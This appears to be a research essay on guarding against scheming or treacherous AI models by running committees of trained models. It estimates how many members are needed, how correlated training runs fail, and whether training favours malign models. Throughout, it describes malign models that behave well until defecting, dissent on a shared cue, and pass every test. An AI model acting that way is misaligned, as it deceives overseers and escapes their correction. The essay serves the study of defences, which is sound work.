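Christiano's worry that many aligned systems might all stop at once applies even if each system could safely wait on its own. Suppose 1,000 companies use payment committees, each committee makes about one query per five-day week, and each query takes ten minutes to answer. If the queries are evenly spread, they add up to about 33 hours of work a day, which five referees can handle. If an unfamiliar tax form makes every committee query on the same morning, the referees have about 167 hours of work, which takes them more than four working days.

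Disagreements are likely to arise in several committees at once if the committees contain the same models or learned from similar data. Malign members could also cause this deliberately by dissenting on a cue that reaches every committee at the same time. The rule would remove them after the referees answered, but the wait for those answers might already have caused harm.

Kosoy suggested leaving the problem to AI, beginning with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world rather than with trillions of supervised robots. A single project avoids a simultaneous stop at first, but doesn't help companies that already run many committees.

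### Irreversible errors with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study when a learner can avoid irreparable harm without constant supervision. In each round, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who plays the part of the referee. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The learner never sees these probabilities. It aims to make both its excess risk relative to the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

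This is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible inputs into many sections, in each of which one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky. A query in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, and a wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. The learner must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of survival is about one in 77,000, while the mentor always survives.

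The learner can succeed if two further assumptions hold. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, when no error is catastrophic. In addition, an action that the mentor chose for a similar input must be almost as safe as the mentor's action for the present one. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe with action a, this "local generalization" requires

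|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. The learner follows a randomized version of weighted majority and queries now and then to update the weights. Before acting, it also checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and it asks if not. The weights keep errors rare, and the similarity check limits the harm of each one.

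The similarity check also protects against malign members, even when every member approves a transfer, because the learner goes ahead only if the mentor has approved something similar. But the measure of similarity must depend on whatever makes the transfer dangerous. If a forged invoice differs from a genuine one by two digits of an account number, the forgery will count as similar under a measure based only on the amount and the date.

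*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to environments in which actions change later situations, some changes are permanent and nobody resets the system. If one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, a learner without help can only guess which to take. With a mentor, if the reward in each round lies between 0 and 1, a learner whose total excess risk is at most R falls short of the mentor's total reward by at most (T + 1)R. The average shortfall per round therefore approaches zero if R does.

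The rates depend on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. In the 2025 method, the excess risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)) and the number of queries grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For n = 1 and T = one million rounds, the learner makes on the order of 32 errors. Each adds about 0.001 to the excess risk, for a total of about 0.03. The same calculation for both methods gives the following orders of magnitude.

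| Method, one million rounds | Dimensions | Queries | Excess risk over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2025 | 1 | 32,000 | 0.03 |
| 2024 | 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 2025 | 10 | 534,000 | 0.53 |

With ten dimensions, the learner queries in more than half of the rounds, and the bound still allows a large risk. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of queries is "only barely sublinear" when n is large, because the mentor has to cover the whole space of situations. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded decisions could reduce the number of queries considerably. Their method also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, and no such detector exists.

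For a committee with a perfect member, the unanimity rule is far better, because its limit of k − 1 queries does not depend on the number of dimensions. The mentor results are valuable because they also cover infinite classes of policies, for which that limit is useless. They also improve on two 2019 results, by Maillard and colleagues and by Kosoy, which used outside help but required a finite number of situations and had bounds on lost reward that grew in proportion to that number.

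All these guarantees compare the learner with its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is unsafe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell conclude that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes application if no mentor is available that is almost always safe.

### Abstaining without a mentor

Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor in *Learning When Not to Learn*. In each round, the learner either abstains and receives zero reward, or follows an existing policy and receives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. It learns about the policy only by following it. The policy is known to work on a typical input, and its reward can change only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

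A learner needs caution because one that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But no method, however cautious, can guarantee a small average loss in every case. Suppose the learner faces 10,000 rounds, all far from anything familiar, and the policy either earns 1 in every round or loses 9,999 in every round. A learner that tries the policy once could lose 9,999, while one that never tries it could miss out on 10,000.

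The algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and only where earlier results have not shown that acting is harmful. If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, its average loss per round approaches zero, though the bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

A malign member can violate the assumption that rewards change gradually. It may earn full reward on 5,000 payments and then cause a disaster on one that looks almost the same, so good results on similar payments are no evidence of safety. Giving abstention a fixed reward of zero also assumes that abstaining is always safe, which is false for the vehicle on the motorway.

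## How many members are needed when benign ones are rare

The unanimity rule protects a user only if the committee contains a benign member. The user cannot identify a benign model by testing, so they must train enough models that at least one is probably benign.

### Independent runs

Suppose each training run yields a benign model with probability p, whatever happens in the other runs. The chance that k runs produce no benign model is (1 − p)^k. To keep this at or below the failure tolerance η, the user needs

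k ≥ ln(1/η) / ln(1/(1 − p)),

which is about ln(1/η)/p when p is small. For η = 1%, ln(1/η) is about 4.6. One benign model takes 1/p runs on average, so being 99% sure of having one takes about 4.6 times that many. The table adds the limits on mistakes and queries from the earlier sections, assuming that the benign member never errs.

| Benign rate p | Members k | Most mistakes, halving (log₂ k) | Most queries, unanimity rule (k − 1) |
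|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 5 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 8 | 458 |
| One in a million | about 4.6 million | 22 | about 4.6 million |

The limit on mistakes grows with log(1/p), while the committee size and the worst-case number of queries grow with 1/p. As p falls from 0.5 to one in a million, the limit on mistakes rises from 2 to 22, and the committee size and worst-case queries each grow by a factor of more than 600,000.

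A stricter tolerance requires relatively few extra members. At p = 0.01, lowering η from 1% to one in a million raises k from 459 to 1,375. An error about p is much more serious. If the user trains 459 models believing p is 1%, but it is really 0.1%, the chance of having no benign member is 63%.

The user cannot save money by stopping at the first benign model, because they cannot recognise it. If they could, they would need only 1/p runs on average and would then use that model alone.

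### The mixture's logarithm and the committee's bill

A Bayesian mixture has nearly the same limit on mistakes. Suppose it gives every model a prior weight equal to the chance that a training run would produce it, so the benign models have total weight p, and suppose no benign model errs. The halving argument, applied to weights instead of member counts, limits the mixture to log₂(1/p) mistakes. For the four benign rates in the table, this bound is 1, 3, 6 and 19 mistakes, compared with 2, 5, 8 and 22 for the committee. At η = 1%, the committee's bound is higher by log₂ 4.6, or about 2.2, before rounding.

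The committee is in effect a random sample from this mixture. It matches the logarithm, but the user has to train every member and run it on every question. The mixture would take even more compute, because the user would have to run every model that training could produce.

A predictor that relies on one model at a time needs far less computation than a mixture, but its error bound is no longer logarithmic in 1/w, where w is the prior weight of the true model. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compare the two using the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over an infinite sequence. The mixture's expected total is at most ln(1/w). For a predictor that scores each possible next symbol by the single model that best explains it, the bound is 1/w + ln(1/w).

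They also give an example in which the larger bound is correct up to a constant factor. The true sequence consists only of ones, and there are N equally weighted models. One model always predicts a one. Each of the others predicts ones up to a different round and zeros from then on, so one wrong model drops out per round. As long as any wrong model remains, some model fits a zero in the next round as well as the true model fits a one, so the predictor gives each outcome a probability of one half. Its total error is (N − 1)/2. With 459 models, its total error is 229, while the mixture's is at most 6.1.

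Poland and Hutter note that training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting amounts to an approximate search for a single best model. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Paul Christiano similarly expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, whereas Kosoy's margin rule has to run many. He estimated that the rule multiplies the computation needed to get answers from trained models by ε/δ, the ratio of the malign weight to the weight of the true hypothesis.

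Christiano assigned significant probability to a ratio of malign to benign models of 2^100 or more. If a model takes a trillion bits to describe, he argued, it would not be surprising if an intended model took 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one, and each extra bit halves the prior weight. Cohen guessed that the treacherous model would take more bits, because it has to compute the truth and also decide when to betray. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to describe than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it. If training produced 2^100 malign models for every benign one, a committee would need about 6 × 10^30 members.

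Kosoy thought efficient algorithms could probably consider several plausible hypotheses at once. She argued that a malign hypothesis already does this, because it keeps track of both its own plans and the world it is attacking. Christiano asked whether anyone knew how to write such an algorithm, and Kosoy said she had ideas but was nowhere near a solution.

At moderate benign rates, a committee is expensive but affordable. Suppose a company has 500 payments a day and each model's answer costs one cent. A committee of 459 costs about $2,300 a day. If a clerk needs ten minutes per query, the worst case of 458 queries takes about 76 hours over the life of the committee. With 4.6 million members, the daily cost is about $23 million, and the committee could query on every payment for 25 years without exceeding its query limit. Training costs also grow in proportion to the number of members, so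 if one run costs $1 million, 459 runs cost $459 million.

The inference bill falls when the rule removes members, but malign members that behave well stay in the committee, so the company keeps paying for their answers. Running only a random tenth of the members on each payment would cut the bill by 90%. But if there is only one benign member, it would be absent from 90% of the payments, and the others could approve a theft in any of them.

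Consensus sampling takes more computation per answer, because each attempt requires one sample and k probability evaluations, as Kalai and colleagues note. With 459 members and up to 44 attempts, one prompt may require about 20,000 evaluations.

### When all runs share the same uncertain p

The formula so far assumes that p is known and the runs are independent. In practice the user is unsure of p, and all k runs use the same method, so if p is lower than expected, it is lower for every run.

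In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger describes two ways training might behave. If training is highly path-dependent, runs on the same data can produce very different models. He cites fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT that learned from the same data but differed in how well they handled new tasks. If path dependence is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same simple solution. For this he cites "grokking", in which a network trained on arithmetic gives poor results for a long time and then settles on exactly the right algorithm. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both possible.

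Adding members to a committee helps much less when training runs tend to find the same solution. Suppose a single run has a 1% chance of yielding a benign model. If the runs are independent, a committee of 459 lacks a benign member 1% of the time. If every run finds the same solution, the models are all benign or all malign, so the committee lacks a benign member 99% of the time, however many models the user trains.

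Between these extremes, the user can describe their uncertainty with a probability distribution over p. The runs are still independent given p, so the overall chance of failure is the average of (1 − p)^k over that distribution. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average is 1/(k + 1), and keeping the chance of failure to 1% requires 99 members. The average benign rate here is one half, but if p were known to be one half, seven members would be enough. Keeping the chance of failure to 0.1% requires 999 members under the uniform distribution and ten if p is known to be one half.

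Many more members are needed if the distribution of p puts a lot of weight near zero. For example, the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, with density proportional to p^(−0.9)(1 − p)^(8.9), has mean 0.01, but half of its weight lies below about one in 16,000 and a third lies below one in a million. The average failure chance is then about 1.25/k^0.1 for large k. Reducing it to 1% takes about 10^21 members, compared with 459 if p is known to be 0.01.

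Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain this slow decline in a different setting. They study language models that make k independent attempts at each of many problems. On any single problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. The average over all problems often shrinks only as a power of k, because a few problems have a tiny chance of success per attempt. They prove that if the density of p near zero is close to C · p^(b−1), the average failure chance for large k is close to

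C · Γ(b) · k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A uniform distribution has b = 1, and the Beta example has b = 0.1. The converse also holds under mild conditions.

In their data, p varies between problems, whereas a committee's user has one training method and does not know its p. The same average applies in both cases, so the number of members needed depends on how confidently the user can rule out very small values of p. If p is certainly at least 0.005, 919 members are enough for η = 1%, whatever the distribution above that value. Schaeffer and colleagues saw a similar effect when attackers tried to make language models comply with 159 harmful prompts. One model, Llama 3 8B, complied with every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, and the attackers' average failure rate on it fell faster than any power of k.

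Adding members cannot remove the risk that the training method never yields a benign model. If that risk is 5%, and otherwise each member is benign with probability p = 0.01, the chance that none of k members is benign is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99^k. This is 5.9% for 459 members and never falls below 5%.

| Belief about p | Average p | Members needed for η = 1% | Failure chance with 459 members |
|---|---|---|---|
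| Exactly 0.01 | 0.01 | 459 | 1.0% |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 99 | 0.2% |
| 0.19 with a 2.7% chance, otherwise 0.005 | 0.01 | 914 | 9.7% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | about 10^21 | 68% |
| 0 with a 5% chance, otherwise 0.01 | 0.0095 | no number is enough | 5.9% |
| 1 with a 1% chance, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | no number is enough | 99% |

The third and fourth rows have the same average and the same correlation between any two runs, 1/11, but one requires 914 members and the other about 10^21. A user therefore cannot determine how large the committee should be from the average and this correlation alone.

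The usual formula for the effective size of a group of correlated judges has the same limitation. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give it as J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) for J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. With 459 members and ρ = 1/11, the effective size is about 11, which describes how much averaging reduces the variance of an error. In the Beta example, though, 459 members are as likely to include a benign one as 39 independent runs with p = 0.01. Afrin and Shihab also cite a result by Chen that pairwise correlation does not determine how often all models fail on the same item.

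### Evidence that models fail together

Language models fail together much more often than they would if their errors were independent. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tests three copies of one model, each trying to interpret the same teammate. All three copies are wrong together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as independence predicts for the Claude models, and 3.5 times as often for GPT-5.4-mini.

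Most of this excess arises because the same questions are hard for every copy, which has the same effect as a shared uncertain p. Suppose half of all questions are easy and never cause errors, while each copy gets 20% of the hard ones wrong. The average error rate is 10%, so if errors were independent, all three copies would be wrong together once in 1,000 questions, but here it happens four times. For the experiment, a statistical model of shared difficulty predicts 3.8 to 11.2 times the independent rate. The remaining excess is specific to each model and grows with accuracy. Mixing different models removes this remainder but not the excess due to shared difficulty.

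Buying models from different companies may not remove even the part that is specific to a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the wrong answers of many pairs of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated relationship, but they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors.

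Fine-tuning one pretrained model many times takes the least compute to produce many members, since pretraining usually takes the most. But it also gives the members more in common. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examines groups of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Groups whose members were pretrained separately were more diverse and generalised better than groups whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even so, all members of the more diverse groups shared some failures, which the language model could exploit.

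These experiments measure ordinary errors, not how strongly benignness is correlated across runs, but they make independence a poor default assumption. A user worried about the 5% chance that a method never works could divide the committee between two methods. If each method independently had a 5% chance of never yielding a benign model and a benign rate of 0.01 otherwise, 293 members from each would reduce the chance of having no benign member to 1%. But the two methods may well fail for the same reason. A commenter on *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post about testing trained models, expected this kind of correlation because alignment may be either easy, so that many ideas work, or hard, so that basically none do.

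### Discarding visible failures

Many training runs produce models that are plainly bad, and the user does not need to put these in the committee. Suppose a run yields a benign model with probability p and a malign model that passes every test with probability u. All other runs yield visible failures. If the tests remove the visible failures and keep every benign model, a share p + u of the runs remains, and the benign rate among them is

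p / (p + u).

Suppose 1% of training runs produce benign members (p = 1%), 9% produce non-benign members that pass the tests (u = 9%), and the other 90% fail visibly. Discarding the visible failures raises the benign rate from 1% to 10%, so the user needs 44 members instead of 459. This cuts inference compute and the worst-case number of queries by about 90%. The amount of training hardly changes, because only one run in ten passes the tests, so finding 44 members takes 440 runs on average.

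The improvement stops at p/(p + u) because the remaining malign models pass the same tests as the benign ones. If p is one in a million and u is still 9%, the benign rate rises only to about one in 90,000, and the committee needs about 414,000 members. To raise the benign rate further, the user has to lower u with a test that catches malign models or with a training method that produces fewer of them.

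How much a test for malign models helps depends on how much more often benign models pass it than malign ones do. In an example from the post on misalignment detectors, 10% of training ideas yield an aligned model, 90% of aligned models pass a test, and 90% of misaligned ones fail it. Passing the test multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by nine, from 10 to 90 to even, so half of the models that pass are aligned. If the base rate is 1% and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned. A committee drawn from those models needs 231 members, compared with 459 without the test.

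Using several tests can help if their errors are independent. Two tests like the first would raise the share of benign models from 10% before testing to 90% among those that pass both. But a malign model that recognises tests can pass all of them, so a second test doesn't help screen it out.

The order of training and testing matters too. In the post's example, the developer could instead train the model with a penalty for failing the test. Under the post's assumption that every misaligned model is close to one that passes, this would probably just turn visible failures into hidden ones. In the formula, u would grow until it included every misaligned model, and the benign rate would return to 10%. In the post, this is an intuition about training, whereas the 50% benign rate from discarding failures follows mathematically from the assumptions.

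A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment. It argues that what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment and how much retraining costs. For a committee, this means keeping at least some tests out of every training run.

The formula also assumes that failed runs do not influence later ones. The original post concedes that developers usually choose their next idea based on earlier test scores. A company that adjusts its method after each failure may end up with one that is good at passing the tests, in which case p/(p + u) for the original method would overstate the benign rate.

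### When one benign member is not enough

Some rules need at least s benign members, so k must be large enough that the chance of having fewer than s is at most η. More benign members also reduce the number of queries. With s perfect members, the earlier rule for a known number of perfect members makes at most (k − s)/s queries. For independent runs with p = 0.01 and η = 1%, the approximate committee sizes are as follows.

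| Benign members required, s | Members k | Most queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 458 |
| 2 | 662 | 330 |
| 5 | 1,157 | 230 |
| 10 | 1,874 | 186 |
| 50 | 6,780 | 134 |

The user can thus pay for more training and inference to save the referee's time, but the saving soon levels off. Even with a very large committee, the limit on queries is still about 1/p − 1, or 99 when p is 0.01. The saving also depends on knowing p. If p is actually 0.005, a committee of 1,874 has fewer than ten benign members about half the time, and a rule that relies on ten benign members may then overrule all of them.

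By contrast, no committee size makes up for a low p when a rule needs a benign majority, as consensus sampling does to avoid frequent abstention. With independent runs and p = 0.9, five members give a safe majority at least 99% of the time. With p = 0.6, the user needs about 130 members for the same probability. With p = 0.1, adding members lowers the chance of a safe majority, from 10% with one model to less than 1% with five. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that assuming s safe models is "neither trivial nor inherently justified".

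The share of questions that at least one member gets right can also overstate how good a committee's best member is. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of them, at least one model is right, but the best single model is right on only 90.5%, because different models are right on different questions. The majority vote does worse still, at 84.3%, because the models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

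Such a committee would act wrongly on at most 1.6% of the questions if it queried the referee whenever its 15 members disagreed. But if it removed members after a single error, it would soon lose all of them. The benign rate p must therefore count only models that stay acceptable on every input, no matter how often at least one member is right.

### Why passing runs cannot be counted as benign

The share of runs that pass the tests estimates p + u, and p could be any part of that sum. The user cannot separate p from u by watching the models in training, because malign models behave like benign ones until they depart. The pass rate therefore gives only an upper limit on p, and so only a lower limit on how many models the user has to train.

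Comparing the members with each other does not solve the problem either. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores of a group of judges cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, their scores and disagreements are the same as if the answer were better and the judges were correct, so detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality.

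The outside measure can also mislead. If the user checks the judges against one stronger model, that model's random errors look like an error shared by all the judges. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two measures with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate model. This separates shared errors from noise in the measures, but only on answers that someone checks. Neither measure can detect a malign model that has not yet departed, because there is no error to find.

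The committee's record can reveal malign members but can't rule them out. When the referee catches one, the user learns that the training method can produce such models. If the referee catches none in a million rounds, the members may all be benign, or the malign ones may not have misbehaved yet. For example, suppose a user trains 459 models and 46 pass every test. The test results would be the same whether five of the 46 are benign, in which case the unanimity rule protects the company, or all 46 are malign and can agree on any payment.

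## How often training produces a benign model, and how to raise the share

Test results give only an upper limit on the benign rate p, so estimates of p rely on arguments about which models training is more likely to produce and on experiments that compare separate runs of the same training recipe.

### Which model is shorter

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether the intended model or a malign one has the longer description. Length matters because each extra bit halves a model's chances.

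Christiano's ratio of 2^100 malign models to each benign one requires a difference in length of only 100 bits, which is one part in ten billion for a model of a trillion bits. He would be surprised if the lengths of the shortest intended and malign models differed by less than a billionth, unless models' skills were very separate from their values.

Cohen expected the malign model to be longer than the benign one. He argued that one could extract the part of a malign model that works out the truth and run it alone, which would give a shorter model that never betrays. Christiano thought this extraction was the hard part. If it worked, he said, the user would need no further protection, because they could take the shortest model that fits the data.

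Demski lists arguments on both sides in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. A benign model only has to predict the world, while a malign one also needs goals and a way to plan. But if the training data describe people with goals and plans, every good model must represent goals and planning anyway, so a malign model doesn't have to add them. Demski also thinks a fairly short piece of added code might turn any model into a treacherous one.

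However, added code alone would not make p small. In the usual version of this prior, every program marks its own end, so the weights of all possible additions sum to at most 1. Together, the malign models that consist of one benign model plus added code therefore weigh no more than that benign model, and p would be at least one half if there were no other malign models. A ratio of 2^100 requires malign models that are shorter because they do not contain the benign one.

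Cohen said he had pictured the difference in length between the two kinds of model as normally distributed noise in the number of bits, whereas Christiano thought in percentages of the total length. The benign rate lies between 1% and 99% only if the two lengths differ by less than about 6.6 bits. If the difference is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 bits, the chance that it is this small is 49%. With a standard deviation of 1,000 bits, which is a billionth of Christiano's trillion, the chance is about 0.5%. In the second case, training almost always yields benign models or almost never does, so a committee of a few hundred is either unnecessary or useless.

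Cohen also argued that a single malign model with an enormous weight can betray only once before a query exposes it. Christiano answered that there would be about 2^100 different malign models, since anyone can pad a shorter program with useless bits. The benign rate is equally low whether there is one such malign model or many. But if one malign model has nearly all the weight, the committee consists of copies of it, which all betray in the same round without disagreeing.

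### Counting goals

Hubinger gave a reason to expect the malign model to be shorter. In his toy model, an aligned and a deceptive agent have the same structure: each considers the available actions and picks the one that best serves its goal. The difference in their lengths is then

length of aligned agent − length of deceptive agent ≈ length of aligned goal − length of deceptive goal.

A deceptive agent can have almost any goal, including a very short one, because wanting something later gives it a reason to behave well during training. The aligned agent behaves well only if its goal contains everything the developers want, and such a goal is probably long. Kosoy accepted this as an explanation of why agents fail when deployment differs from training, but denied that it applied to her proposal to train on synthetic environments, where training and deployment would not differ and the objective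 would be simple.

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, bases what he calls the counting argument on the variety of deceptive goals. He defines a schemer as a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Its goal could be paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as the goal extends beyond the end of the training task. A model that performs well without scheming needs a much more specific goal. On this argument, schemers therefore outnumber non-schemers among the models that do well, so training should be expected to select a schemer.

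Carlsmith does not fully trust this strict version, because training may favour one class of models regardless of how many members it has, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may eat at the only Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese ones. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

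Carlsmith also doubts that simpler goals save much capacity. A model with a trillion parameters probably knows at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. If they take up at most 1% of its capacity, each takes up at most a millionth, or a million parameters. That would still be an overwhelming difference if every bit halved a model's chances. But his main point is that a capable schemer also needs the concept of honesty to understand its training, so the only extra thing an aligned model needs is a connection between that concept and its motivation.

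Picking one concept out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. As a rough estimate, if exactly one of them makes a benign goal and training picks among them at random, p is one in 10,000, and a committee needs about 46,000 members for a failure tolerance of 1%. That is a huge committee, but far smaller than the 6 × 10^30 members that Christiano's ratio requires.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. They describe a network trained to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. An astronomical number of functions fit those examples, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong, yet the network learned to solve problems it had not seen. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when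 nothing is known to favour any of them. They reject the principle because its result depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

Several commenters replied that one should count settings of a network's parameters instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complex ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. One commenter argued that counting and simplicity are then the same argument, since a short specification leaves many bits free to take any value. Another asked what counting adds once the possibilities are weighted by simplicity. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general form as an inference from "many more Xs than Ys" to "probably an X", unless there is a strong reason to expect Ys. Simplicity may be such a reason, but only if simple models tend to be benign, and Christiano and Cohen disagreed about whether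 they do.

Belrose and Pope think that the kind of simplicity networks favour makes scheming less likely. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour completely in response to a subtle sign that it can escape. They put the probability that scheming arises on its own at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Carlsmith puts it at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat better than humans and understands its own situation, if its developers train it with standard methods on long, varied real-world tasks.

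The addition example refutes the strict counting argument, but it is weaker evidence about p. People find out that networks generalise well by checking their answers on new inputs. A malign model would pass the same checks, so the success of ordinary generalisation is weak evidence that such models are rare.

The table shows how many members each position would require if runs were independent and every model that was not malign were benign.

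| Position | Chance that a run yields a malign model | Members needed for η = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Malign models are 100 bits shorter (Christiano's example) | almost 100% | about 6 × 10^30 |
| One goal in 10,000 is benign, all equally likely | 99.99% | about 46,000 |
| Carlsmith's estimate for schemers | 25% | 4 |
| Belrose and Pope's estimate for schemers | 0.1% | 1 |
| Malign models are 10 bits longer (in line with Cohen's view) | 0.1% | 1 |

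The figures of four members and one member should be treated with caution. Carlsmith notes that models that are not schemers can also deceive or try to escape, for example to obtain reward within the current task. His 25% also reflects uncertainty about how training works in general, which adding members does not reduce because all runs share it. Demski thinks uncertainty about whether a method produces safe models is "probably almost entirely correlated" between runs.

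### The chance of drawing a trained network at random

If training picked parameter settings at random from those that do well, one could estimate p by measuring how much of the parameter space benign models occupy. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, developed a way to measure such volumes. They start from a trained network, move away in many random directions, and record how far they can go before its predictions change noticeably. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000 that parameters drawn at random from its initialization distribution would behave almost identically to the trained model.

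This number is the chance of hitting one particular behaviour without any training, whereas p is the chance that training ends in any of the many behaviours that count as benign. The value of p depends on how the total volume of benign models compares with that of malign models that perform equally well. Scherlis and Belrose also think real training probably does not sample models in exact proportion to volume, though they find a weaker version of the proportional-sampling hypothesis reasonable.

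Their method is also far too imprecise to settle the dispute over 100 bits. Their estimate for Pythia is about 1.2 billion bits, so 100 bits is less than a ten-millionth of the total. The simplest version of the estimator usually gives a result that is too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve on it by sampling more often in directions where the network's behaviour changes slowly, but they do not know how accurate the improved estimate is.

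The volumes do provide some indirect evidence. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters normally, and a "poisoned" version that was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both did well on the ordinary training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse and occupied a smaller volume. The difference in volume was visible even on training images where the two networks behaved alike.

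A committee's user needs a test that detects bad models from inputs on which they behave well. The volume test detects extra complexity, so it would catch malign models if Cohen is right that they are more complex than benign ones. If Christiano is right, the malign models would have the larger volumes, and a user who discarded the networks with small volumes would discard the benign ones.

Scherlis and Belrose suggest instead measuring the volume of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume would be almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour, and its sum over all benign behaviours would be p. They leave the measurement to future work.

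The most direct way to estimate how often training produces a benign model is to train many networks and count. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and colleagues (2020) typically trained between 10,000 and a million small networks per experiment, each until it made no errors on the training set. They then counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared. If a pattern never appears in 10,000 independent runs, its true rate is probably below three in 10,000. But a malign network gives the same answers as a benign one on any test set that lacks its trigger, so this count would group them together.

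### How much runs of one recipe differ

Hubinger claims that separate training runs resemble each other, based on evidence that the predictions of very large networks vary little from run to run, and vary less and less as networks grow.

An early experiment on language models shows both strong agreement and large differences between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs used the same pretrained model and data, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT.

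All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind as the training data. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentences designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". They got the following results on four kinds of test.

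| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6% | 84.8% | about 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra phrase, as in "the judge behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Guessing would give 50% on the last three. The ordinary scores therefore gave no hint of which models had learned more about sentence structure.

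A committee could do better on the swapped sentences than on the passive ones. If it contained only the best and worst models on the swapped sentences, they would disagree on about 66% of them and send those to the referee, but they would agree on the wrong answer for the other 34%. Even the best of the 100 models was far from reliable on this test, so p was zero in the sample. On the passive sentences, no model scored above 4%, so any two would agree on the wrong answer at least 92% of the time.

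All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 ordinary examples, and all were wrong on 526. If all 100 stayed in a committee that acts only when its members agree, it would query on at least 28% of the examples and act wrongly on up to 5.4%.

Other experiments show a similar contrast. In one cited by McCoy and colleagues, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on a task that required combining lookup tables. Most failed to combine the tables in new ways, but a small number did it well. According to *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023), Sellam and colleagues repeated BERT's pretraining with different random seeds and found that the resulting models differed more on unfamiliar kinds of data than on familiar ones.

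Sometimes runs split into two groups. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on image models that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. Each configuration had five runs that differed only in how the training examples were batched. In one of the two best configurations, four runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets and one did much worse on all three. In the other, three did well and two did much worse.

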